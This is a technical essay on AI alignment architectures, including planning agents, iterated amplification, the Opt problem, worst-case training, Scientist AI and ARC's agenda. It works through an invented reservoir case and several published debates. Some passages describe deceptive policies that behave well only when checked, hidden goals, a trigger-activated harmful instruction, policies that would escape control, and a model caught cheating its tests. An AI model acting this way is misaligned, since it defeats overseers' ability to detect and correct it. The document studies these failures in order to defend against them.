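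Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, tested a planner with a perfect world model by replacing its learned predictions with the true behaviour of the simulated environment and leaving everything else unchanged. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which tries 300 random action sequences, keeps the best 30, generates new sequences around those and repeats this 30 times. With the perfect model, success rose only from 66 to 77 per cent on a cube-moving task and fell slightly, from 88 to 86 per cent, on a two-room task.

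Most of the remaining failures came from the search. In 127 of the 139 failed attempts with the cube, and in 86 of 87 with the two rooms, the planner's candidates included no successful action sequence at either of the two points the researchers checked. When the candidates did include successful sequences, the planner's scoring nearly always ranked one of them first. The result covers two tasks, one scoring method and a fixed search budget, and a larger budget might have changed it.

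Gao and colleagues then added a network trained on demonstrations to recognise promising actions, and started each search from a similar demonstration. With the ordinary learned world model, success rose to 95 per cent on the cube and 99 per cent on the two rooms. The demonstrations drew the search towards actions a demonstrator might take, roughly as the base distribution does for a quantiliser, although here the purpose was to find good plans at all.

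## The learned heuristics that guide the search

Gao and colleagues' planner usually failed because its search never tried an action sequence that would have worked. Christiano's planner relies on its policy and value function to prevent this. The search examines mainly the gate schedules that the policy favours, out of 282 billion for a single day. The value function supplies many of their scores, because playing out every simulation to the end would take too much computation.

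These two networks can spoil the result even if the world model and the utility function are sound. AlphaZero's search picks the action with the highest score, Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a point N = 1,600 times, with the actions tried so far averaging 0.5. If a safe gate setting is still untried (n = 0, Q = 0) and the policy gives it a probability of P = 0.0001, its score is 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004. The search will not try it until about 25 million visits, however highly the utility function would rate the result. Improving the utility function doesn't immediately help, because the policy still suggests actions that scored well under the old one.

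### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero, learned its heuristics by playing against itself. In October 2017 Christiano used it to illustrate his own proposal, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The program learns two functions of the current board. One, p, gives each move a probability, and the other, v, predicts which player will win. Training repeats three steps:

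1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 1,600 steps of MCTS, guided by p and v, and plays the move that the search prefers.
2. p trains to predict the moves that the search chose.
3. v trains to predict who won the finished games.

The search is the amplification step, and training p on the search's moves is the distillation step. With about 250 legal moves at each turn, there are 62,500 sequences of two moves, far more than 1,600 steps can cover. If p has learned to narrow the choice to three good moves at each turn, 1,600 steps can cover every promising sequence six moves deep.

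The finished games matter as much as the search. Christiano described AlphaGo Zero's amplification as MCTS plus a rollout, which normally means playing on quickly from a position in the search to see who wins. *fig s shortform* objects that AlphaGo Zero had dropped rollouts, and quotes the original paper, which treats the finished games as a separate way to evaluate the policy. A game of Go has a winner even if both sides move at random, so v always has a real result to learn from. A reply to a reader of Christiano's essay accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable than amplification, which lacks such a signal.

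The reservoir agent's value function has less reliable training targets than v, because they come from the world model, the reward function and the value function's own earlier estimates. Real storms would provide data about the river, but not about how good the outcome was.

Success at Go also makes it easy to miss the distinction between capability and alignment, which matters elsewhere. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, describes a well-aligned but weak program as one that tries to win and fails, and a capable but badly aligned program as one that is very good at reaching positions with some other property. One could build the latter by combining MCTS with a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily.

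AlphaGo Zero can behave a little like this too. If v overrates a bad position, the search steers towards it. But the search also evaluates the positions that follow, and if these are worse than v predicted, their values provide a correction. Mennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment, while distillation loses some of each because it only approximates the search. The loop works because the gains exceed the losses. He would judge iterated amplification by the same standard, accepting flaws introduced by distillation as long as the next round of amplification corrected them.

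However, search corrects only the errors it comes across. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) reports that even superhuman systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Self-play evidently leaves serious errors that an opponent can find by looking for them.

### When better search makes the policy worse

A Go program's search looks for wins, which is what its designers want, so a better search is an improvement. But Christiano warned that using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. Suppose the goal is to keep a water-level gauge below 2 metres, and the policy starts by imitating careful operators. At first the search finds slightly better times to open the gates. In later rounds it looks further ahead and finds a pattern of releases that keeps the reading low by burying the sensor in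 silt. The policy then learns to suggest that pattern directly, and after enough rounds it retains little of the operators' care.

Christiano's 2018 design is meant to prevent this with a better utility function, whereas his 2017 essay suggests replacing the search. The new system would think longer about a decision by calling its model many times, as AlphaGo Zero does with p and v. He hoped that if the model already wanted, in some sense, to be aligned, more thought would make it both smarter and better aligned.

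### Search by amplification

Thinking longer has to include some search, because tasks such as finding a gate schedule require trying many possibilities. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai argued that a search inside an amplification step would be exponentially slow, while reinforcement learning presumably would not be. Christiano replied that AlphaZero's search tree is also exponential, and that it handles this by using its trained network at the ends of the branches to search deeper each time.

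William Saunders worked out how amplification might do the same. The task is to find a string of binary digits, s, that meets some condition, which Wei Dai wrote as F(s, t) = 1. F is fixed and t varies from case to case. At the reservoir, t could be the weather forecast, s could list the hours when the gate is open (1) or shut (0), and F could check whether the town stays dry. There are 2^d strings of length d, so a naive search takes about a million checks for 20 hours and 1.1 trillion for 40. Saunders proposed to build up gradually:

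1. Amplify a starting agent so that it searches all strings of a short length, d0, at a cost of 2^d0.
2. Distil the results into a faster agent, which learns what parts of the tree it can skip.
3. Amplify the faster agent to search strings of a greater length, d1. Because it skips so much, this costs less than 2^d1.
4. Distil again, and continue with longer strings.

Wei Dai asked what happens if the shortcuts work only at the old length. Suppose the agent became fast by learning that the first digit of s almost always equals the parity of t (whether t has an odd or even number of 1s). Given a problem one digit longer, it asks one copy of itself for a solution that starts with 0 and another for one that starts with 1. Each copy still has d0 digits to find, and a rule about the first digit doesn't help with the others, so each copy has to do the full 2^d0 search. The agent at the top could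 skip one of the two searches if it could consult the rule, but the rule exists only in the network's weights.

Saunders solved this by having the agent ask a copy of itself how likely each branch is to contain a solution, then search the more promising branch first. The network can learn from the results of earlier searches to answer this question quickly. Its answers can reflect the parity rule even though nobody has stated the rule. AlphaZero's value function guides its search in a similar way.

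The saving depends on how far the agent trusts the answers. Let there be exactly one solution, and let the answer favour the right branch with probability r at every level. If the agent searches the favoured branch completely before turning to the other, the average number of strings it checks is

1 + (1 − r) · (2^d − 1)

For 20 digits and r = 0.95, this is about 52,000, a tenth of the 524,000 expected if it picks branches at random. The number still roughly doubles with each extra digit, and, as Saunders acknowledged, the worst case doesn't improve.

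An agent that skips unlikely branches can do much better. It might check only the strings that depart from the favoured branch at most twice. There are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 of these, and if the errors at different levels are independent, they include the solution 92 per cent of the time. For 40 digits, allowing up to four departures gives about 102,000 strings and a 95 per cent chance of success. When this search fails, the agent can't tell whether it missed the solution or there was none.

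Wei Dai pointed out that the added question suits only some heuristics. The agent might instead have learned to run an algorithm G on t to produce a list of guesses for s, and then check them in order. Estimates for one branch at a time would capture this only imperfectly. Saunders replied that amplification only needs enough of the heuristics to carry over that the searches keep getting longer. Similarly, AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, started by predicting experts' moves, and it needed to learn only enough of their heuristics to guide its search.

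Christiano added that an agent able to run G on short problems might also be able to run it on long ones. But simple deep reinforcement learning was not good at this kind of generalization, so within some range of abilities, an unaligned agent might solve a problem that an aligned one could not. He was content for amplification to fail wherever reinforcement learning also fails.

Heuristics that carry over can still be unsafe. Saunders thought imperfectly learned heuristics might cause alignment problems unless someone finds a way to search safely. An overseer who hears that a branch is 80 per cent likely to contain a good schedule can't tell whether the estimate depends on the river or on what she has approved in the past.

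### The Opt problem

Christiano posed a simpler version of the problem in *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) by assuming that search is cheap. He imagines a magic box, Opt. Its input is a program U that scores every string of n bits, and its output is the best string:

Opt(U) = argmax over x of U(x)

Using the box takes only n times as much computation as evaluating U once. For 100-bit strings, that is 100 evaluations instead of 2^100 (about 10^30). Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can also find programs, which makes it a rough model of machine learning.

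Two calls to Opt are enough to build an unsafe agent. Its designers collect data from many sensors, including a reward channel, and use Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well. They then use Opt again to find a policy, π, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. If the reward channel is hard to influence and the agent plans far ahead, it may gain power over the world to secure its reward.

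Christiano asks for an agent, built with the same box, that gains influence just as effectively but uses it to give people security and the resources to grow wiser. The agent should remain responsive to their instructions and be at most a constant factor less efficient. He would also welcome a clear argument that no such agent can exist, because it would show what a solution must look like in realistic cases.

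Iterated amplification does not meet this demand. It needs either a series of agents, each of which helps to oversee the next, or a training method that proceeds in small steps. A series would take many calls to Opt, whereas the unsafe agent takes two. Ordinary machine learning proceeds in small steps because it is a local search. It changes the current network slightly each time, so that network can help to compute the reward for the next change. Opt maximises a single fixed objective and goes straight to the best string, so there is no current network to help compute the reward.

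Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that a small change which improves the model at its main task wouldn't make it worse at computing rewards. Christiano said he would train the model on both tasks, perhaps half and half. He acknowledged that the evaluation tasks keep changing during training, and that learning both must not be much harder than learning the main task alone.

A series of agents might still be practical if each had twice as many bits as its overseer. Agents of n, n/2, n/4 bits and so on have fewer than 2n bits in total, so the series would need only about twice the resources of the largest agent alone. But Christiano thought a solution would more likely avoid amplification. He hoped to use Opt to find a second policy, π+, that answers questions using everything π knows, so that people could ask it what to do. This requires an objective that rewards good answers, and an argument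 that some suitable π+ is only slightly more complicated than π. By "everything π knows" he meant roughly what an idealised Bayesian would believe after learning that π earns a high reward.

Opt makes it easier to test a policy. If a program can recognise bad behaviour on any input, one call to Opt finds an input on which the policy behaves badly, if there is one. Buck Shlegeris noted in the comments that Opt can't directly find a policy with a good worst case, because U would need to call Opt to score each candidate, and the box doesn't allow that. Designers could refuse to run any policy that fails the test, so that the worst outcome is a system that does nothing. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted that anyone could write a program to recognise bad behaviour. Christiano hoped to get most of that program by using Opt.

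He regarded failure on the Opt problem as only slightly bad news for machine learning, since local search may be easier to align. He also described an easier target, in which Opt uses brute force and needs 2^n evaluations. If nobody could match even that impractically slow agent, he would be relatively pessimistic. Wei Dai warned that people might fail without learning why. Cryptographers generally trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody knows how to prove that every cipher above a certain speed is insecure. An impossible alignment problem might likewise remain unsolved without anyone proving it impossible.

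Christiano's later work on eliciting latent knowledge has much the same aim as π+, under conditions closer to real machine learning, but the ELK report left that problem open. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about feedback on behaviour narrows the choice of objectives. It doesn't settle the Opt problem, because U receives the whole program and could score how the program works as well as what it does.

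### Training for the worst case

A real policy network, such as the one in the reservoir agent that learned to watch the gauge needle, ends up with whatever goals happened to earn good scores in training. Yudkowsky thinks that Christiano tends to assume training for a behaviour produces that behaviour, and that it actually produces something that mostly conforms but has strange exceptions. Christiano agreed, in a response in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, that his approach faces legitimate difficulties, including how to avoid "optimization daemons" (goal-directed processes that arise inside a trained system) when the system is about as smart as its overseers.

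He was less worried about ordinary errors on new inputs, because a model can train on those inputs too. He thought the evidence so far fitted an online regret bound, which limits how much more a continually trained model loses in total than the best fixed model. If this excess loss grew with the square root of the number of decisions, it would be 100 points after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the average would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 per decision. But the bound would still allow all 1,000 points to be lost in a single decision.

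*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the stakes as decisive for the same reason. It argues that continuous training can maintain an upper bound on a system's errors after deployment, so debate training might be sufficient where a small number of mistakes is acceptable. That would not include opening a gate above a town. The sketch mentions that methods for eliciting bad contexts, situations where the system would misbehave, might provide further robustness.

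Christiano's worst-case training is an attempt to find such situations before they occur. He focuses on malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to actively cause harm, rather than on simple incompetence. An amplified overseer studies the policy with whatever interpretability tools are available and judges its behaviour on each input that an adversary finds. Recognising a harmful plan may take more intelligence than the policy has, so amplification is supposed to keep the overseer more intelligent than the policy.

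Some bad inputs can't be produced in advance. The informal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a hypothetical system with a built-in instruction to kill everyone if it ever receives the solution to a certain logic problem. The adversary may be unable to solve the problem and so unable to trigger the instruction, but anyone who finds the instruction can object to it. Similarly, the reservoir's policy might behave well until it reads a genuine report that the operators have lost the power to override it. The adversary can't supply a genuine report, but it can describe one, and the overseer can work out from the policy's internals how the policy would respond.

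Hubinger developed this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. If α is a description of some class of inputs, one natural penalty is

P(α) · P(bad behaviour | α, π)

Suppose α covers one input in 100,000 and the overseer thinks the policy would misbehave on 80 per cent of those. The penalty is then 0.000008, which would hardly affect training unless the designers multiplied it by the size of the harm. Following Christiano, Hubinger looks for a standard of acceptable behaviour such that people can be happy with any model that always meets it and also does well on average. Meeting the standard must not make training much harder, or a competitor will train models without it.

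Adversarial training could still miss some failures. Christiano considers the case in which finding the Nth way to fail takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would reach the 24th, and a thousand times as much computing power would add only ten more. A policy meets far more situations in the world than in training, so it would eventually fail in ways the adversary had not found. Imagined inputs make the adversary's job easier, but the overseer's estimate is only as good as her understanding of the policy. Training against the failures she understands may also leave only the ones she doesn't. Christiano therefore advises developers with any doubt about their methods to treat a catastrophic flaw as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of patching the flaw and carrying on.

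A deceptive policy would make tests on real inputs unreliable too. Ofer argued that a model trying to deceive its testers would behave differently depending on whether they could check the input. Christiano replied that if every input can be checked, a model that behaves well whenever it can be checked is safe. The reservoir's overseers don't meet that condition, because they can't judge every possible storm.

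Verification would avoid the search for examples by proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. It needs a definition of bad behaviour that a computer can apply, and in this design the overseer's judgement provides the definition. Christiano suggested using a slow, reliable model of the overseer to verify a fast one, and repeating this at each round of amplification. A reader objected that a proof might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Christiano thought the overhead could be modest if good behaviour is easy to achieve and the main task uses almost all of the network's capacity.

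His main reason for hope is that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, makes parts of a network intelligent only if they are used during training. A sophisticated plan to seize the reservoir should therefore rely on parts that are active on ordinary days, when an overseer can examine them. He compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans might obey perfectly in every test, but looking inside their heads would reveal that they work only because they fear death and would escape if they could.

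These safeguards are also practical only if they don't slow development too much. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 essay estimated how much longer it would take to build a highly capable agent by amplification using only supervised learning that people could trust to be safe. The commenter gave a 5 per cent chance that it would take at most twice as long as an unrestricted project, a 30 per cent chance of at most ten times as long, and a 60 per cent chance of at most a hundred times as long. These were personal guesses, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

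Redwood Research's 2022 study *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tried the simplest form of the method, with real inputs only. A generator suggested ways to continue a text, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some with a tool built to help, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found. The researchers concluded that they could set the classifier to be very conservative. But people can recognise an injury in a few sentences of text without amplification, and such a classifier is much simpler than a policy that might conceal a goal.

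Work from 2026 suggests that a concealed goal would be harder to find. Biddulph and Carroll found exploitative strategies easier to spot in prompts than in models trained by reinforcement learning. A planner's policy, like those models, stores its strategies in weights. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating but could not tell from its tests how much cheating it had missed. Neither study used an amplified overseer or imagined inputs to look for what they had missed.

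## Which components the safety of the design depends on

A policy that never misbehaves can still flood the town if its world model is wrong about the river. Christiano's 2018 proposal sets three conditions for the agent to be safe and three for it to be competitive, and the two lists cover different parts of the system.

### Conditions for safety and for competitiveness

In the safety conditions, "bad" stands for whatever definition of misbehaviour the designers settle on, such as incorrigibility:

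1. On average, the reward function prefers behaviour that is competitive and leaves the user in control.
2. No input leads the policy to choose an action, or the value function to rate one highly, because it is bad.
3. No input leads the reward function to score behaviour higher because it is bad.

The reservoir's operators can check how the reward function ranks plans on average by looking at a sample of plans. The other conditions must hold for every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, so they need worst-case training.

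The words "because it is bad" make these conditions weaker than they look, since they allow ordinary mistakes. For example, a reward function may give a schedule 5 points too many because it undervalues a field of barley. It breaks the conditions if it adds 5 points whenever the hand controls fail, because an agent that nobody can interrupt earns more later. Overseers can correct ordinary mistakes as they turn up, but a preference for plans that nobody can interrupt becomes more dangerous as the search improves. People can't tell the two apart from the score alone, because they have to know why the network gave it.

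Competitiveness depends on three other things. The world model learned by amplification has to be nearly as good as one fitted directly to data. The reward function has to be good enough to produce competitive behaviour. The worst-case methods have to remove bad behaviour without much loss of performance, for example from needing a far larger network.

Some flaws in the world model would only make the agent weak, but others would make it dangerous, even though the world model is listed only among the conditions for competitiveness.

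### What each part has to do

The table applies the distinction between "on average" and "always" to the whole design. The entries on what the utility function, the policy and the value function must do follow Christiano's conditions. The other entries combine his later proposals with the objections to them.

| Component | What must hold | On average or always | What a failure causes | What could catch it |
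|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | The tree gives good answers and knows whatever the systems it judges know | Average for forecasts, always for inputs that could corrupt the tree | Judgements of fact and of value go wrong together | Measurements, for forecasts; nothing else in the design, for values |
| World model | It forecasts well and keeps the things people value separate from the sensors that report them | Average for accuracy, always for the separation | Plans that only look good on the sensors | The human prior and independent measurements |
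| Utility function | It prefers competitive behaviour that leaves people in control, and never rewards badness | Average for the preference, always for the rest | The planner aims at the flaw | Overseers who review top-ranked plans; a limited search |
| Search | It finds good plans and stays where the scores are reliable | Average for quality, always for the limit | A weak agent, or one that exploits errors in the scores | A policy that doesn't suggest such plans; overseers |
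| Policy and value function | They never favour an action because it is bad | Always | The search pursues a different goal | Deeper search, for some errors; overseers who inspect the networks |
| Distillation | The fast model answers as the amplified overseer would | Average for ordinary errors, always for catastrophic ones | Errors build up over rounds, or a hidden goal enters any learned part | The next round of amplification; worst-case training |

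Most of the checks in the last column rely on an amplified overseer's judgement, so they can fail together. Suppose the human prior, the review of top-ranked plans and the inspection of the policy each miss one flaw in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss one flaw in 1,000. Now suppose 5 per cent of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three checks inherit from the same overseers, and the checks miss the other flaws independently at the original rate. About 5.1 per cent of flaws then get through, roughly fifty times as many.

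The objections to HCH therefore matter more than one might expect from its single row, because a bad HCH spoils the world model, the utility function and the tests that might have revealed the problem, whereas a bad search affects only the agent's plans. Measurements can reveal some errors in the world model, such as when a river rises after a forecast of low water, but no comparable check reveals that the overseers have misjudged what matters.

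### A world model that leaves out tampering

In this invented case, opening and closing the lower gate every few minutes during a storm shakes the gauge's float until it sticks about a metre too low. The operators have done this in 40 of the 1,000 storms on record. Each time, the river stood at about 1.9 metres and the gauge showed 0.9. Nobody noticed the error, because the banks are 2.2 metres high and the town stayed dry.

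The background model, Z, has one quantity for the river's level, which the gauge displays in the model. Z fits the records by treating the pulses as lowering the river by a metre. Its forecasts of the gauge are as accurate as any network's, so it can pass a competitiveness test that compares forecasts of observations.

Now a heavier storm is coming. If the operators release water steadily beforehand, the river will stay at 2.1 metres, but the town will lose some of its summer supply. If they pulse the gate during the storm, Z predicts that the river will reach 1.5 metres, but it will actually reach 2.5 and flood the town. A planner that looks ahead with Z can aim for the drop in the river that Z wrongly predicts the pulses will cause, though it can't aim for a stuck float, because Z doesn't include one.

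The utility function is correct. It scores outcomes by the river itself and ignores the gauge, giving 10 points for a dry town with a full reservoir, 6 for a dry town with a lower reservoir, and −100 for a flood. But it receives the level that Z predicts, so it gives the pulsing plan 10 points and the steady release 6, and the planner pulses the gate.

Planning for the worst case doesn't help either. The planner might have three versions of Z, which predict levels of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 metres after pulsing, and 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 metres after the steady release. In the worst case, the town stays dry after pulsing and floods after the steady release, so the planner still pulses the gate. It guards only against possibilities that some version of Z includes, and all three versions treat the gauge and the river as the same thing.

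A quantiliser does somewhat better because its bound doesn't depend on Z. If the operators would pulse the gate in 4 per cent of storms, and the quantiliser picks at random from the top 10 per cent of their schedules, it pulses the gate in 40 per cent of storms. That is ten times as often as the operators, which is the most its bound allows. If the operators never pulsed the gate, the quantiliser wouldn't either. The protection comes from the operators' habits, and the quantiliser can still overoptimise a wrong forecast within them.

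During the storm the gauge shows 1.5 metres, as Z predicted. This becomes another record in Z's favour, and the policy learns to suggest pulsing sooner. An overseer who looks for actions that the policy chose because they were bad finds none, since the policy chose this action for its predicted effect on the river. Read literally, all three safety conditions can hold while the town floods. Christiano would probably call this incompetence rather than malice, and his worst-case methods aim mainly at malice. But the unsafe baseline would have led to the same outcome, with a reassuring gauge reading and a flooded town.

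The error has to be fixed in the world model. A hydrologist who reads Z might ask why letting the same water through in bursts should lower the river by a metre. High-water marks on a bridge, or another record independent of the gauge, would be better evidence. Suppose people give a Z that models the gauge's float separately from the river a prior 4 points lower, because it is more complicated. For each storm that leaves a mark on the bridge, the new Z assigns a probability of 0.9 to what happened and the old one assigns 0.05, a difference of 2.9 points, so two such storms are enough to reverse the ranking. If every instrument can fail in the same way, no such evidence exists, and the operators face the ELK problem.

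### Other ways to divide the burden

In *Learning the prior*, people judge whether a world model is plausible, and in amplification they judge whether the outcomes the model predicts are good. Other modular designs are intended to need less of this judgement.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes training a world model only to predict observations, then searching it for the operator, the person whose values the agent should serve. It assumes an architecture like EfficientZero, a game-playing system that searches with a learned model. A program called the Agentometer picks out the agents that the world model represents, and a classifier identifies the operator among them. Another program, the Utiliscope, infers what the operator wants from her behavior. The agent then searches explicitly for plans that score well under the inferred utility function.

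The Utiliscope assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want and that what they want is fairly simple. If K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a utility function U, then

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does better than the operator by U)

To use invented numbers, the goal "keep the town dry" might take 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,000 might achieve it better than she does. The goal "do exactly what she did on each past day" might take 60 bits, and one random policy in a million might achieve it better. The first goal then gets about a billion times the weight of the second, so her mistakes count as lapses in skill rather than as things she wanted.

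This design must find a person inside a learned model, though it does not need HCH or human scores. According to the proposal, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running in a neural network. The Agentometer might also rate a chess program or a thermostat above a person, because these can have simpler goals and pursue them more effectively. The design would not prevent the flood either. Even if it correctly inferred a wish for a dry town, it would still rely on a model that does not distinguish the gauge from the river.

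The design's proposers came to doubt parts of it. One had thought misaligned goals inside learned components were a minor issue for model-based agents, but came to think they were the main problem with this approach. Another no longer expected such architectures to lead to general AI, and thought the core of intelligence would be a powerful search learned within a single network. A third still thought modularity might make alignment easier, but by less than expected.

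Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, removes the planner and the utility function from the learned part. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims. For example, they record an article's assertion that a dam is safe as "this author wrote that the dam is safe", and the Predictor estimates the dam's actual safety as a hidden variable. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it does not directly select for a Predictor that tries to influence events.

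Separate code determines how the predictions are used. One part, the guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much an output would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer. If a schedule raises the estimated chance of a flood from 1 to 3 per cent, the log-odds rise by 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the schedule.

A Predictor could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm, so Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

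P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Neither value has been measured, but "Learning world models and utility functions by iterated amplification, and planning with them" argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that C should be small because nothing in training rewards the coordination.

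The bound covers hidden aims but offers little protection against ignorance. It counts as dangerous whatever an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data would judge dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether that reasoner would recognise the relevant hazards. If the data don't reveal the stuck float, the guardrail can pass the pulsing plan without violating the theorem. Much depends on how the data are worded. Recording that the river stood at 1.5 metres, instead of that the gauge showed 1.5 metres, rules out the possibility of a faulty float.

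They also acknowledge that the design doesn't fully solve ELK, because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that an aim hidden in such beliefs would either show up in the system's written explanations or require a pattern of wrong predictions that training would penalize. A reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier account of the proposal, doubted that calling a system non-agentic shows much, because one can label the same outputs classifications or moves, and can also describe an ordinary language model as merely predicting the next word. The objection matters more if someone attaches a planner to the Predictor, because the planner would then search for actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, and the safety argument doesn't cover such agents.

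In guaranteed safe AI, safety depends on a proof. People supply a world model and a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier has to prove that the AI's output meets the specification in that model. Critics reply that nearly all the difficulty is in determining whether a model implies harm. If people can understand the model's variables and define harm in terms of them, checking a plan is comparatively easy. But getting understandable variables from a model that contains as much knowledge as the AI has requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

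Defenders answer that this depends on how people build the world model. Humans and language models could write one that is readable from the start, and it need not cover everything. For example, engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Critics doubt that this extends to ambitious safety claims, because almost anything in the world can affect the outcome. The reservoir example partly supports both sides. A rule that the gate may move at most twice an hour would prevent the pulsing without a model of the river, but someone has to think of the rule first. A proof that the town stays dry is only as reliable as the model of the gauge.

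### Whether supervisors keep pace with planners

In all these designs, whatever judges a plan must understand it about as well as whatever produced it. Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, debated this in December 2022. They considered a network in which one output, the planner, proposes actions and the other, the supervisor, answers questions about their consequences. A human questions the supervisor and decides the reward for both outputs, which learn from the same data.

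Alfour described a supervisor that can judge plans up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability without the supervisor gaining it too. The planner might have learned to reason deductively, or to repeat a prediction step more times than it did in training, but a supervisor in the same network could use either skill to predict where the plan leads. The supervisor also receives the results of the planner's experiments.

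Alfour replied that much of the planner's thinking might move outside the network. A system that searches the internet, tries ten techniques and keeps the one that works is partly made up of its notes and tools, and it may build a successor. The network's own beliefs would then explain less and less of what the whole system does, and the supervisor would see less of the computation that matters. Christiano thought this only moved the problem to the successor. If the successor is hard to align, he argued, the reason should already apply to the first system. He also thought faster change would bring faster work on the problems it causes. Alfour worried that the system might become dangerous before it became good at alignment.

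They agreed that a network with just a pencil and paper can think in ways that the network alone can't. Such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without anything inside the network representing that it was doing so.

Christiano's argument shows that the supervisor can have the knowledge it needs, but not that it will report what it knows. He said that training can always select a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, and will select a different one only if it scores better. The human simulator in the ELK report is an example, because it scores better whenever the human is wrong. Christiano told Alfour that his own research focused on the gap between what the planner understands and what the supervisor reports.

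Some optimists treat the whole process as an induction, where each aligned model helps align a slightly more capable one. One of them takes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the aligned starting point and cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, supervised a stronger misaligned model. The experiment is some evidence that a single step can work, but over many steps the induction holds only if later models also correct earlier mistakes.

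In Christiano's planning agent, the search and the overseers share Z, so the policy and value function are the main way the planner can use knowledge the overseers lack. The weights of these networks can encode information about which plans succeed that is not in Z.

### Frontier systems in 2026

Few of the most capable systems have parts that operators could inspect or replace in this way. As Bengio and colleagues describe, a large language model is usually trained first to predict the next piece of human text, then to give answers that human evaluators prefer. The same weights end up holding both the model's information about the world and its tendency to choose one action over another.

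During training, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, which makes it roughly equivalent to the utility function, but the language model usually runs without it afterwards. There is normally no separate planner either. The model may write out a plan and revise it, and surrounding software may let it try several, but the same network proposes the steps, predicts their results and often judges them. Some researchers doubt that these components can be cleanly separated at all, because reasoning well about the world requires choosing what to think about next, which is already a kind of action.

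This lets people repair one component without changing the other. If the town decides that salmon matter, the operators of Christiano's agent can train a new utility function and leave the river model alone. With a single language model, further training could change its forecasts along with its preferences, and nobody could tell from the answers alone which had changed. The experimental planners built by Sommer and Schilling and by Gao and colleagues also have separate world models, but they handle small simulated tasks.

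Some of the design still applies to language models. An amplified overseer can supply the ratings used to train one, and the need to rule out rare catastrophes applies to any network. The diagnosis of the traced failure applies less well, because a language model has no separate variable for the river's level that an overseer could compare with the gauge.

Current work at ARC doesn't require separate parts. One of its researchers, speaking only for himself, says ARC plans to watch a network during training, record the structure that training adds to the weights, and use this to estimate how often the network will cause a catastrophe. ARC would then train the network to lower the estimate. Catastrophes may be too rare to turn up in samples, as in Kokotajlo's example, so ARC wants to estimate the rate from the weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

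ARC has a method that, on average over random weights, estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using the structure in such weights to improve the estimate.

The plan also needs "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. This function may be far too slow to run. It is the same as the utility function of Christiano's agent, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The version he finds most plausible resembles the ELK report's chain of delegation, in which the AI keeps the user safe and leaves hard questions to her future self.

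That function would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. The researcher considers this a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve. He suspects that the tools, if they work at all, could train a model to defer to people in this way, but he doesn't expect ARC to be able to test such methods for years.
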